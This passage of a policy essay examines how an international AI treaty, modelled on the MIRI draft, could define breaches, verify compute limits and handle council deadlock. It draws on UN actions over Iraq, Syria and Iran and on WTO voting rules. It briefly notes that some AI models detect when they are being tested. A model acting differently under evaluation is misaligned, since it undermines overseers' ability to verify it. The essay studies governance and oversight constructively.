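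The Office of Legal Counsel had better evidence in the UN's press release, which announced that "any false statement or omission" would count as a breach. It could also have pointed out that paragraph 3 required an accurate and complete declaration, so a false one already failed to comply. The Office wrote that it had found nothing in the resolution's history to support the stricter reading, but it cited only public statements, and Negroponte had given his assurance in a private meeting.

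On 19 December, three weeks into inspections, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that omissions in the declaration amounted to another material breach.

A drafter can prevent this dispute by listing each breach separately and writing "any one of the following" or "all of the following" above the list. Deciding how serious a lapse must be is harder. Greenstock had suggested that the inspectors report only "systematic interference", but the final text covers "any interference". Straw told Parliament that the text did not define "material breach" because international lawyers already knew the term. Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, expected France and Russia to quibble over whether a violation was serious enough. Grading breaches in the text, with a lighter response to minor ones, would leave less to quibble about. Errors in paperwork need a separate rule, since any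 large declaration will contain some. The obvious rule is to consider whether the state knew about the error and whether it corrected it when asked.

### Inspectors' reports and states' reports

The negotiators argued about the word "and" a second time, over who could bring a breach to the Council. An American draft of paragraph 4 would have sent breaches to the Council under paragraph 12 alone, and a later version referred to "paragraphs 11 or 12". Paragraph 11 covers reports from the chief inspectors, Blix and ElBaradei. France's ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, insisted on "11 and 12". He said that with "or", the Council might meet on a report from one of its own members, and different members would then submit conflicting reports.

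The sponsors gave way and presented the new wording as a "substantial change". But London had told its mission to keep "or" in paragraph 12, where the Council undertook to meet on a report under "paragraphs 4 or 11". According to the Iraq Inquiry, this was meant to allow a member state, as well as Blix, to make a report. Lavrov asked whether paragraph 4 required the inspectors to report before the Council held its discussion. Greenstock replied that a further breach would return to the Council, but did not say whether the inspectors had to report first. France and Britain could therefore cite different paragraphs to support their views.

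The source of a report mattered because the inspectors and governments had different interests. The Council had replaced the first inspectorate, the UN Special Commission, partly because of allegations that Western intelligence agencies had used it to spy on Iraq. Its successor, UNMOVIC, recruited its own staff and could receive intelligence from governments but gave none back. A report from such a body would be harder to dismiss as a pretext than one from a government already moving troops to the Gulf. Distrust of government reports was sometimes justified. When Powell presented American intelligence to the Council in February 2003, his central claims about Iraq's weapons were wrong.

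A rule that only inspectors may report excludes evidence that governments gather from satellites, intercepted communications and informants. It also lets a state prevent reports about a site by keeping inspectors away from it. It is better to let any party report but to limit what its report can trigger. For instance, a government's allegation could require the inspectors to investigate without counting as a finding.

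Blix told the Council on 28 October that his organisation would bear a large responsibility in reporting Iraqi interference, and that its reports would have to be accurate. He added that war and peace would not be in the inspectors' hands, because they would only report and the Council would decide on the consequences. This was true only if someone other than the inspectors and the governments preparing to fight made a decision after the report. Otherwise, an inspector who reported that Iraq did not cooperate might be starting a war, and would have a strong reason to soften the report.

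### From a report to a determination

France tried to add the missing step to paragraph 4 on 2 November. It proposed that Iraqi failures would constitute a further material breach "when assessed by the Security Council", so no breach would exist until the Council had found one. The United States answered with a text under which they would constitute a breach "and will be reported to the Security Council for assessment", which meant the breach would already exist when the report arrived. Lavrov tried again on 7 November, also without success, complaining that Washington wanted the whole Council to accept in advance that some unpredictable future event would be a breach.

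The IAEA separates reporting a breach from confirming it. Under its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply and, if so, informs the Security Council.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and eleven abstained. No member of the Board has a veto, so Russia and China could not block the finding as they could have in the Security Council. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations. The Board did not find that Iran was building a weapon. Rafael Grossi, the Director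 General, said a few days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, a day after the vote. The timing does not show that the finding led to the attack, and the Board had not authorised force and had no power to do so. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli strikes, and the American strikes nine days later, as precedents for the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft agreement. A finding made in such tense conditions should specify exactly which obligation the state broke and which responses follow. Otherwise governments and the public can easily mistake a finding about poor cooperation for one about a bomb.

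### Limits that inspectors can measure

The MIRI draft defines its main breaches by numerical limits. It requires approval for training above 10²² FLOP, bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and limits post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP. MIRI added the post-training limit because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the released models, but a treaty can forbid large modifications to them.

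These limits complement the rule on chips. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, the most that anyone could own outside a monitored facility, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second if they run at 8-bit precision and half their maximum speed. At that rate they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, ten weeks to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared but legal hardware could cross the reporting threshold fairly easily, but would need much longer to cross the prohibited one.

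Arms control agreements have used numerical limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that such caps prevent disputes over the interpretation of vaguer language. But caps prevent these disputes only if the parties have agreed how to count. Under the MIRI draft, the number of operations is the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total, and a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The parties would still have to settle whether several runs on one model count together.

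The greater weakness is that computation is only a proxy for danger. MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has also fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a system that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, so a fixed threshold would permit much more capable systems. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better methods and lets its technical body revise the thresholds.

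Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state can comply with a technical rule while defeating the policy behind it. This applies to limits on test scores as well as limits on the number of operations. They suggest that negotiators set conservative limits and reassess them as understanding improves. But a conservative limit will catch some harmless projects, which is a reason not to let exceeding the limit trigger the heaviest responses on its own.

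### Limits that need judgement

A treaty could instead forbid dangerous capabilities directly. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That is what the treaty is meant to prevent, but inspectors could not safely wait for proof that an AI had this capability. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits, which can be measured, is aimed at superintelligence.

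The presumption makes enforcement easier but is hard on the accused. Read literally, it applies to a company that exceeds the limit by one percent through a miscount just as it does to a secret state programme. In Resolution 1441 the Council left open how serious a breach would be, whereas this presumption treats every breach as maximally serious. The parties could keep the numerical limit as the test for a breach but let the accused state rebut the presumption about its purpose.

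Other provisions of the draft rely on judgement. The technical body can pause an approved training run that shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, and the research restrictions cover work that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence. Honest experts could disagree about whether either standard had been met, and so could hostile governments.

Suppose a treaty limited how much a state could let AI speed up its AI research, and left each state to judge whether it had reached the limit. An outside evaluator with access to internal data might estimate that one state's models were already improving twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping with the research. The government could reply that the speed-up came from better chips, or that it had not happened yet.

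Other states could not easily settle the disagreement, because the government could withhold the most informative evidence on the reasonable ground that sharing it would help rivals speed up too. The government would then be judging its own compliance, and if sanctions or an airstrike might follow, it would have strong reasons to delay admitting a breach. If a treaty uses a limit of this kind, someone other than the party it binds has to see the evidence and determine whether the limit has been crossed.

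AI-assisted research also complicates the definition of a breach. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, a state could make forbidden progress by running models it already has, which limits on training would not cover. When MIRI published its draft in 2025, it thought that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence.

### What verification can establish

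Baker and colleagues divide verification into parts. Inspectors must check that a state accurately declares how it uses its AI chips, that those uses obey the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so the whole system is roughly as reliable as that check.

Verification is more promising at declared sites, where inspectors could compare a data centre's electricity use and network traffic with its declared work. They could also repeat part of that work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such methods, but that a determined state could probably circumvent the chip-based and device-based ones until researchers have developed them much further. Scher and Thiergart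 (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that giving human inspectors physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

Hidden sites are more difficult, especially small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Banned research may need even fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s, half of what the MIRI draft lets anyone own unmonitored. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable, although developers would need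 larger ones to confirm that many of their ideas work at scale.

Testing the models themselves yields limited evidence. Inspectors would first have to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the state actually uses. A good score shows that a model has an ability, but a model that scores poorly may have it too, because better prompting or further training might bring it out. Some models also detect when they are being tested. Scher concludes that an unexplained gain in test results can indicate a need for further investigation but cannot prove a violation.

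For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and national intelligence to be the most effective sources. France's position in 2002 was that reports should come only through the inspectors. Under that rule, an AI agreement would miss nearly all the violations that matter most. But other states will trust intelligence from a rival government least, as they did in 2003. An AI agreement therefore needs states' reports more than the Iraq inspections did, and its need for an independent check on those reports is at least as great.

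Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, and that inspectors could presume it hides a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The first suggestion is sound, because it gives the parties a provable violation to respond to when a government refuses access. Iraq is a warning against the second. It obstructed inspectors for years, many governments inferred that it was hiding weapons, and after the invasion no stockpiles turned up. A state may refuse access to hide cheating, protect military secrets or conceal its weakness from a neighbour. A treaty should therefore penalise refusal itself, without treating it as proof of another violation.

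A treaty also needs a way to decide whether a government is responsible for a violation. Private companies carry out most large training runs, so a hidden run might be a company's crime or a state's policy. Baker and colleagues propose using the duty to report as a test. A government normally learns about violations on its own territory sooner than foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one suggests complicity. This inference is reasonable for a data centre that uses as much power as a town, but much weaker for a few dozen chips in a warehouse, which a government could more easily miss. The MIRI draft already obliges a state to report and halt any illegal run it discovers.

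When the evidence remains ambiguous, there are options between punishing a state and dropping the matter. Baker and colleagues list a series of steps, starting with requests for clarification, followed by focused investigations and more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that a state switch off some of its data centres while they investigate. This is expensive for the state and may be unfair to it, but it is reversible. The last step is a partial penalty, to deter a state from combining many ambiguous violations into a significant one. Such a penalty punishes a state on suspicion, so the case for it is much weaker unless the governing body has first determined that a violation occurred.

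### Challenge inspections

States usually turn a suspicion into evidence through a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Under the MIRI draft, any party may request one if it has credible information. The Executive Council must then approve the request by consensus, and the inspected state and the requesting state must both accept the inspectors. A state does not have to admit more than twenty such inspections a year.

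The Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. *Article X*, an undated version of the same provision on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority. A majority of two members is still both votes, so the lower threshold would help only if the council grew.

Scher and colleagues modelled the mechanism in their MIRI draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 but reversed its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the vote. The MIRI draft lets a suspected state with a council seat block an inspection on its own.

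At declared sites, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, so either side can block a run. At undeclared sites, a disagreement between them blocks the inspection instead. The draft would therefore be much stricter with developers who disclose their work than with states that conceal it. Both governments would still use their own intelligence services to look for violations, and the draft forbids them to obstruct each other's satellites and similar methods. This would partly make up for blocked inspections, but a satellite can show that a building uses a lot of power without showing what the computers inside are calculating.

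Borrowing the Convention's rule would not guarantee inspections either. Scher points out that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under that treaty. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, or governments may find the request too hostile to make. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites would avoid the second problem, since nobody would have to make an accusation.

### Wording that separates a report from a determination

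Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council must determine that a violation occurred before it can demand the surrender of chips or call for sanctions. But a separate article allows a state to take Protective Actions, including military ones, where there is "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. No one else has to confirm that evidence first, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. The most drastic response in the draft therefore requires the least proof. The draft's defenders could argue that a state facing extinction must be able to defend itself without waiting for a committee, but the need for speed doesn't make the evidence more reliable.

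A drafter must also decide who votes on whether a breach has occurred. On a two-member council, an accused state with a vote can block the finding. Without its vote, its rival would decide alone, which neither Washington nor Beijing would accept. The solution is to add more states, which the MIRI draft allows. With enough members, the council could exclude both the accuser and the accused from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. Both governments might well refuse, because they would give up some control over their own cases.

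The following text assumes a council of that kind. It leaves the consequences of a deadlock to a separate clause.

1. Each of the following acts is by itself a breach of this Agreement:
   - (a) conducting a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or knowingly allowing one within a Party's jurisdiction;
   - (b) operating an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or knowingly allowing one within a Party's jurisdiction;
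   - (c) refusing inspectors the access that this Agreement requires.
2. A false statement or omission in a declaration is a breach only if the Party made it knowingly, or failed to correct it after the Technical Body asked.
3. The Director-General or any Party may report a suspected breach. A report is an allegation. It obliges the Technical Body to investigate, and it does not entitle any Party to take measures under this Agreement.
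4. The Technical Body shall send the Executive Council its findings of fact, the evidence for each, its degree of confidence and any dissenting opinion. A finding of fact is not a determination of breach.
5. Only the Executive Council may determine that a Party has committed a breach. The Party concerned and any Party that reported the matter shall not vote.
6. A determination shall name the obligation that the Party has broken, state whether the breach is minor or serious, and list the measures that it permits. A breach of paragraph 1(c) does not establish a breach of paragraph 1(a) or 1(b).

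## What happens when the council meets and does not agree

A governing body can receive a well-documented report, meet on time and still adopt nothing. The Security Council has handled this possibility in three ways, and deadlock followed each time. In Resolution 1441, it left the consequence of deadlock open. In its 2013 resolution on Syria's chemical weapons, it made any penalty depend on a further vote. In 2015, it arranged for sanctions on Iran to return unless it voted to keep them lifted.

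### Iraq: a duty to meet and nothing more

Paragraph 12 of Resolution 1441 required only a discussion. By February 2003 the Council had held several, and its members still disagreed. On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution that did not mention force. In its main paragraph, the Council would have decided that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity, the determination that Resolution 1441 had left open.

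Few members supported the draft, so on 7 March the sponsors changed it. Under the new version, Iraq would have failed to take its opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. The United States or Britain could have vetoed that conclusion, so a deadlock would have produced the finding they wanted. But the Council first had to adopt the draft under its ordinary voting rules, and only Bulgaria openly joined the three sponsors, leaving them five votes short of the nine they needed.

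On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said that France would vote against the draft whatever the circumstances, and Russia also said it would vote no. British ministers blamed Chirac for the failure, although the sponsors lacked the nine votes they needed even without a veto. Greenstock announced on 17 March that the sponsors would not put the draft to a vote and reserved the right to take their own steps to disarm Iraq. The sponsors avoided a recorded defeat by withdrawing the draft, and each side relied on its own reading of the older resolutions.

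A drafter who copied this rule into an AI agreement would write:

> On receiving a finding of breach, the Executive Council shall meet within 48 hours to consider the situation and the need for full compliance.

The deadline in this sentence applies only to the meeting, so the sentence is less strict than it looks. To add a second sentence beginning "If the Executive Council adopts no decision within fourteen days", the negotiators would have to decide what happens in that case while they were still willing to talk to each other.

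### Syria: penalties that needed another vote

On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan on 27 September in *Resolution 2118* (2013). In paragraph 21 it decided, "in the event of non-compliance with this resolution", to "impose measures under Chapter VII". The paragraph also covered "any use of chemical weapons by anyone" in Syria.

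Although the Council had already decided to impose measures, the paragraph does not name them, set a date or identify who would establish non-compliance, so they would not take effect automatically. A bank, for example, cannot freeze an account under unspecified measures. In practice, imposing any measures would require another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Sergey Lavrov, who had become Russia's foreign minister since the Iraq negotiations, told the Council after the vote that the text allowed no automatic coercion.

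The reporting rules were much more exact. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, had to report every month. If its Director-General reported a delay, the OPCW's Executive Council had to meet within 24 hours and consider whether to inform the Security Council.

The arrangement achieved a good deal at first. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, perhaps because the American threat was still fresh. But attacks with chlorine, a common industrial chemical, had already begun. The Council condemned them in March 2015 and repeated its promise to impose measures. It did not create a body to identify the attackers until August 2015, when it set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW. By October 2016 the investigators had attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government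 forces and one mustard-gas attack to Islamic State.

The condition in paragraph 21 was now met. Britain, France and the United States proposed travel bans and asset freezes on 21 people, companies and organisations, and a ban on supplying helicopters to the Syrian government. On 28 February 2017 nine members voted in favour, the minimum needed to adopt the draft, but Russia and China vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against, and three members abstained. Russia argued that the evidence was too weak.

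Five weeks later a sarin attack killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the investigators again blamed the government. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed three attempts to extend their mandate. The mandate lapsed, so the veto, which had already protected Syria from penalties, now protected it from further findings as well.

The OPCW's member states, who vote without a veto, went further than the Security Council. In 2018 they gave the organisation the power to identify attackers, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. The penalty was mild and came seven years after the first chlorine attacks. But the two bodies had similar evidence about the same government, and their different voting rules largely explain why only one of them acted.

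An AI agreement could adopt the rule from Resolution 2118 and avoid its vagueness by listing the measures:

> After determining that a Party has committed a breach, the Executive Council may impose any measure listed in Annex B by a two-thirds vote. No measure in Annex B takes effect without such a decision.

This rule suits measures that are costly or hard to reverse, such as the permanent surrender of chips. If members are seriously divided over whether a state deserves such a penalty, it is reasonable for the deadlock to protect that state. The rule is poorly suited to quick, temporary responses.

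### Iran: sanctions that returned unless the Council objected

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were the five permanent members of the Council, Germany and the European Union. Western governments were reluctant to lift UN sanctions if Russia or China could later veto their return. The solution was snapback, a clause under which lifted sanctions return after a fixed period unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Paragraphs 11 to 13 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) set out the procedure:

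1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes "constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
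4. The notifying state can stop the process by informing the Council within the 30 days that the parties have resolved the issue.

The Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto can block only the relief. The sanctions resolutions that return were also already complete, with lists of banned goods and frozen accounts, whereas for Syria the Council would have had to negotiate every measure.

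At the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015), where all fifteen members voted for the resolution, US ambassador Samantha Power said that "the United States or any other participant" could start the process. France's ambassador spoke of reinstating sanctions automatically. Supporters of the 2015 resolution thus presented automaticity as an advantage, whereas the sponsors of Resolution 1441 had denied that theirs contained any.

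The procedure does not require anyone to determine that Iran has broken the deal, because the notifying state's belief is enough. A permanent member could in theory notify the Council, veto the draft resolution that would continue sanctions relief, and so restore sanctions against the wishes of the other fourteen members.

The United States attempted this in 2020, after President Trump had withdrawn from the deal in May 2018. On 14 August, the Council rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran, and six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent a snapback notification. He argued that paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant and that no provision removes a state from the list. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant. FDD's *UN Security Council Nixes Resolution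 to Halt Reimposition of Sanctions Against Iran* (2025) notes that Washington's European allies were among those opposed.

Pompeo's literal argument was respectable, but the resolution assigned no one to rule on it. Indonesia, which held the council presidency in August, and Niger, which held it in September, declined to put a draft to the vote. Secretary-General António Guterres said the position was too uncertain for him to act. Washington declared the sanctions restored on 19 September, but almost no other government applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the notification in February 2021. Even an automatic clause depended on a collective judgement about whether the state invoking it was entitled to do so.

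### The European notification of 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, as The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported. They acted then partly because the resolution and the right to restore sanctions were both due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the deal took effect. A fixed end date like this gives governments a reason to use the procedure before they lose it, even if talks are going well.

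The three governments offered to postpone snapback if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the agency in Cairo on 9 September, but France judged that Iran had still not taken concrete steps.

On 19 September the Council voted on the draft to continue the relief. South Korea proposed it as president of the Council (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The draft would have failed even if no member had a veto, which gave the outcome more legitimacy than the American attempt. Snapback still decided the outcome, because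 under the ordinary rule the nine opponents would have needed to pass new sanctions, which Russia and China could have vetoed.

A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026, in a draft reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). It failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Slovenia and Sierra Leone said they could not support an extension without specific conditions for Iran. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

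Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called any effort to revive the sanctions "null and void", and Russia's representative told the Council that there had been no snapback. Russia had published its legal case two weeks before the Europeans acted, in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Polyanskiy, 2025). It argued that the Europeans could not notify the Council until they had exhausted the deal's own dispute procedure, which begins in a Joint Commission of the participants and can continue with their ministers and a three-member advisory board. The Europeans had invoked that procedure in January 2020, but Russia replied that the commission had never agreed to start it and that the parties had never settled when its time limits began to run or which days counted.

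The British ambassador answered that the Council required only a notification. The wording of the resolution supports her. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's procedures, and Mutalov (2025), in *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, explains that readers ordinarily treat verbs such as "urges" and "recommends" as creating no obligation. Russia has some support in the deal, which calls on a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. But if the commission had to agree unanimously before the procedure could start, Iran, which sat on it, could always have blocked snapback, and the Western governments are unlikely to have accepted that in 2015.

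Russia had a better argument, which was that a state in breach of an agreement cannot claim rights under it. The Europeans had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift in October 2023. Iran had begun exceeding the limits only in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions. The Europeans considered their 2023 decision a response to Iran's breaches, which Iran considered a response to the American withdrawal. A court could have worked through that sequence, but none had jurisdiction.

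Polyanskiy also warned that the restored sanctions could last indefinitely, because Resolution 2231 contains no procedure for lifting them a second time. The older resolutions allow the Council to end the measures once it determines that Iran has complied, but that would take an ordinary vote, so a single permanent member could keep the sanctions in place with a veto. An AI agreement that makes penalties easy to impose should also include a workable way to lift them.

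### The restored sanctions in 2026

A year after snapback, governments still disagreed about whether UN sanctions on Iran were in force. The sanctions include a freeze on Iranian assets, a ban on arms deals and restrictions on the missile programme. The European Union reinstated its own matching sanctions within days. Russia and China maintained that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's consideration of the subject had ended. Under paragraph 9, however, the resolution would not expire on that date if the earlier sanctions had returned. Both positions therefore depended on whether the European notification was valid, and nobody had the authority to decide that.

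The UN's sanctions machinery barely functioned. Snapback revived the committee of Council members that oversees the sanctions, and the Secretariat put the committee's website and sanctions list back online. But the committee works by consensus, so Russia and China could block almost everything it tried to do. In April 2026 they opposed an American request to update the list and rejected the experts the Secretariat had proposed for a monitoring panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the committee still had no chair in September.

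The dispute spread to the rest of the Council's work. In March 2026 Russia and China blocked the monthly programme because it included a briefing on the committee. The United States, as president, convened the briefing anyway, and members approved the agenda eleven to two. Vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, so the majority could hold a meeting about the sanctions, but it could not make the committee function.

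By August the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on chairs for any of its committees, the longest such delay in its history. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, as saying that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for snapback. In June, Liberia had proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions while the committee could not, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

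The expert panel never started work. Resolution 2231 had ended seven earlier resolutions, but snapback restored only six. It did not restore Resolution 2224, the last to renew the panel's mandate, so the panel came back under Resolution 1929 of 2010, which had created it for one year. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) gave the expiry date of the panel's mandate as 26 September 2026.

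Nine days before that, Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the expert panel's mandate that eleven members supported. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that members had to agree on the experts by consensus and never had. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. VOA reported that the United States had earlier accused Russia of breaching the restored sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Russia replied that the panel had no legal basis.

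An analyst had told RFE/RL in September 2025 that he would judge snapback by whether the West managed to recreate the panel. Snapback failed that test, though the test is harsh, since the sanctions still gave willing governments a legal basis to seize cargoes and freeze accounts. But those governments now have to find violations themselves. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions a possible monitoring team made up of France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Governments set up their own team for North Korea after Russia vetoed the panel there in March 2024. Such a team's reports will carry less weight with anyone who distrusts the countries that write them.

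Snapback also did not restore inspectors' access to Iran's uranium. They have been unable to verify the stockpile since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. The IAEA had estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade.

Snapback protected the sanctions from a veto, but a veto could still block appointments and renewals. Russia had already ended the investigation in Syria by vetoing its renewal. A drafter should therefore decide what happens to the inspectors, the budget and the expert posts if the governing body cannot agree. The simplest rule is that they continue until the body votes to end them.

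### When the accused has a vote

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no seat on the Security Council when it dealt with their cases. Russia had one in February 2022 and used its veto to block a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. On MIRI's two-member Executive Council, the state whose conduct is in question would normally have a seat and be able to block a decision in the same way.

Suppose American inspectors find evidence of a forbidden training run in China, and China denies it. Without a default rule in the agreement, China would refuse to join a finding, and the United States would declare a material breach and resume its own training. The deadlock would probably end the agreement.

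If penalties need a second decision, China would withhold its consent and no penalties would follow. Syria needed Russia to protect it this way, but China could protect itself, as could the United States if it were the one accused. The agreement would formally remain in force, but neither government would have much reason to fear its penalties.

Snapback removes the accused state's power to block penalties, but it lets the accuser impose them alone. The United States could start measures against China by declaring that it believed China had cheated, then refuse to join any consensus to stop them. China could do the same to the United States. No wording can make a two-member consensus council impartial, because deadlock favours the accused if penalties need a vote and the accuser if stopping them needs one.

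The idea of taking away the accused state's vote dates back at least to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute when its Council adopted a report on it. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions on peaceful settlement, so the rule does not cover sanctions or force under Chapter VII. Members have seldom insisted on it even where it applies. In 2022, Norway told the Council that, in the spirit of the Charter, Russia should have abstained, but Russia's veto stood.

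If the Executive Council grew to nine states and neither the United States nor China could vote when one accused the other, seven states would vote and a two-thirds majority would require five. Suppose the United States accused China. If penalties required a council decision, China could block them with the support of three states. If they took effect unless the council rejected them, the United States would need only three supporters to keep them in place. The default rule would matter most when the other members were divided, and both governments would spend the years before a dispute seeking their support.

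Washington and Beijing have both accepted a comparable loss of control in trade.

### Reversed voting in trade disputes

Before 1995, a panel's ruling in an international trade dispute took effect only if every government agreed, including the one that had lost. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) now adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. They use the same rule to approve retaliation against a government that ignores a ruling. The United States and China have both lost cases under this system. In 2022 a WTO arbitrator allowed China to impose countermeasures on up to $645 million of American trade a year.

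WTO reversed voting is more defensible than snapback because an independent panel hears both sides before a complaint can lead to a penalty. Retaliation is limited to the harm the complaining country has suffered, and an arbitrator calculates the amount if the parties disagree. Governments therefore know roughly what losing a case would cost, which makes the rule easier to accept in advance.

The WTO also neglected appointments. It had stopped requiring consensus to adopt rulings, but its members still chose the judges of its standing Appellate Body, which hears appeals, by consensus. One powerful member could therefore block appointments, and the United States did so for years because it thought the judges had exceeded their powers. In December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. From then on, a losing government could stop a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the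 body could not hear.

Automatic consequences can also make a body reluctant to find a breach. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board had strong evidence that North Korea had not declared all its nuclear activities. According to Mutalov, the Board deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance" because that finding would have obliged it to report the matter to the Security Council. It wanted to avoid escalation and gave North Korea a last chance to admit inspectors. The Board found non-compliance in April, after North Korea had announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This temptation will be stronger when the automatic response is heavier, so it is wise to begin with measures that the accused state can survive and that can be reversed under the agreement.

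### Wording for an automatic response

An AI agreement has no old sanctions to restore, so its drafters would have to write the automatic measures in advance. These could include suspending the benefits of membership. For example, if the United States had relaxed its controls on selling advanced chips to China as part of the bargain, it could suspend those sales. Extra inspections and a pause in approvals for new training runs would also be reversible. Such a pause may cost a company many millions of dollars if the finding is wrong, but if nothing is done about a correct finding, the forbidden run may finish while the council argues, and no later vote can undo it. This justifies starting temporary measures automatically, but not permanent ones.

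The text below assumes an enlarged Executive Council and treats the first measures as provisional, so they can start before the council finds a breach.

1. If the Technical Body finds that a Party has probably committed a serious breach, the provisional measures in Annex A take effect seven days after it sends the finding to the Executive Council, unless the Executive Council rejects the finding by a two-thirds vote.
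2. The Party concerned and any Party that reported the matter shall not vote, and the Executive Council shall not count them when it calculates a majority.
3. Annex A contains only additional inspections, a suspension of approvals for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and a suspension of chip sales to the Party concerned.
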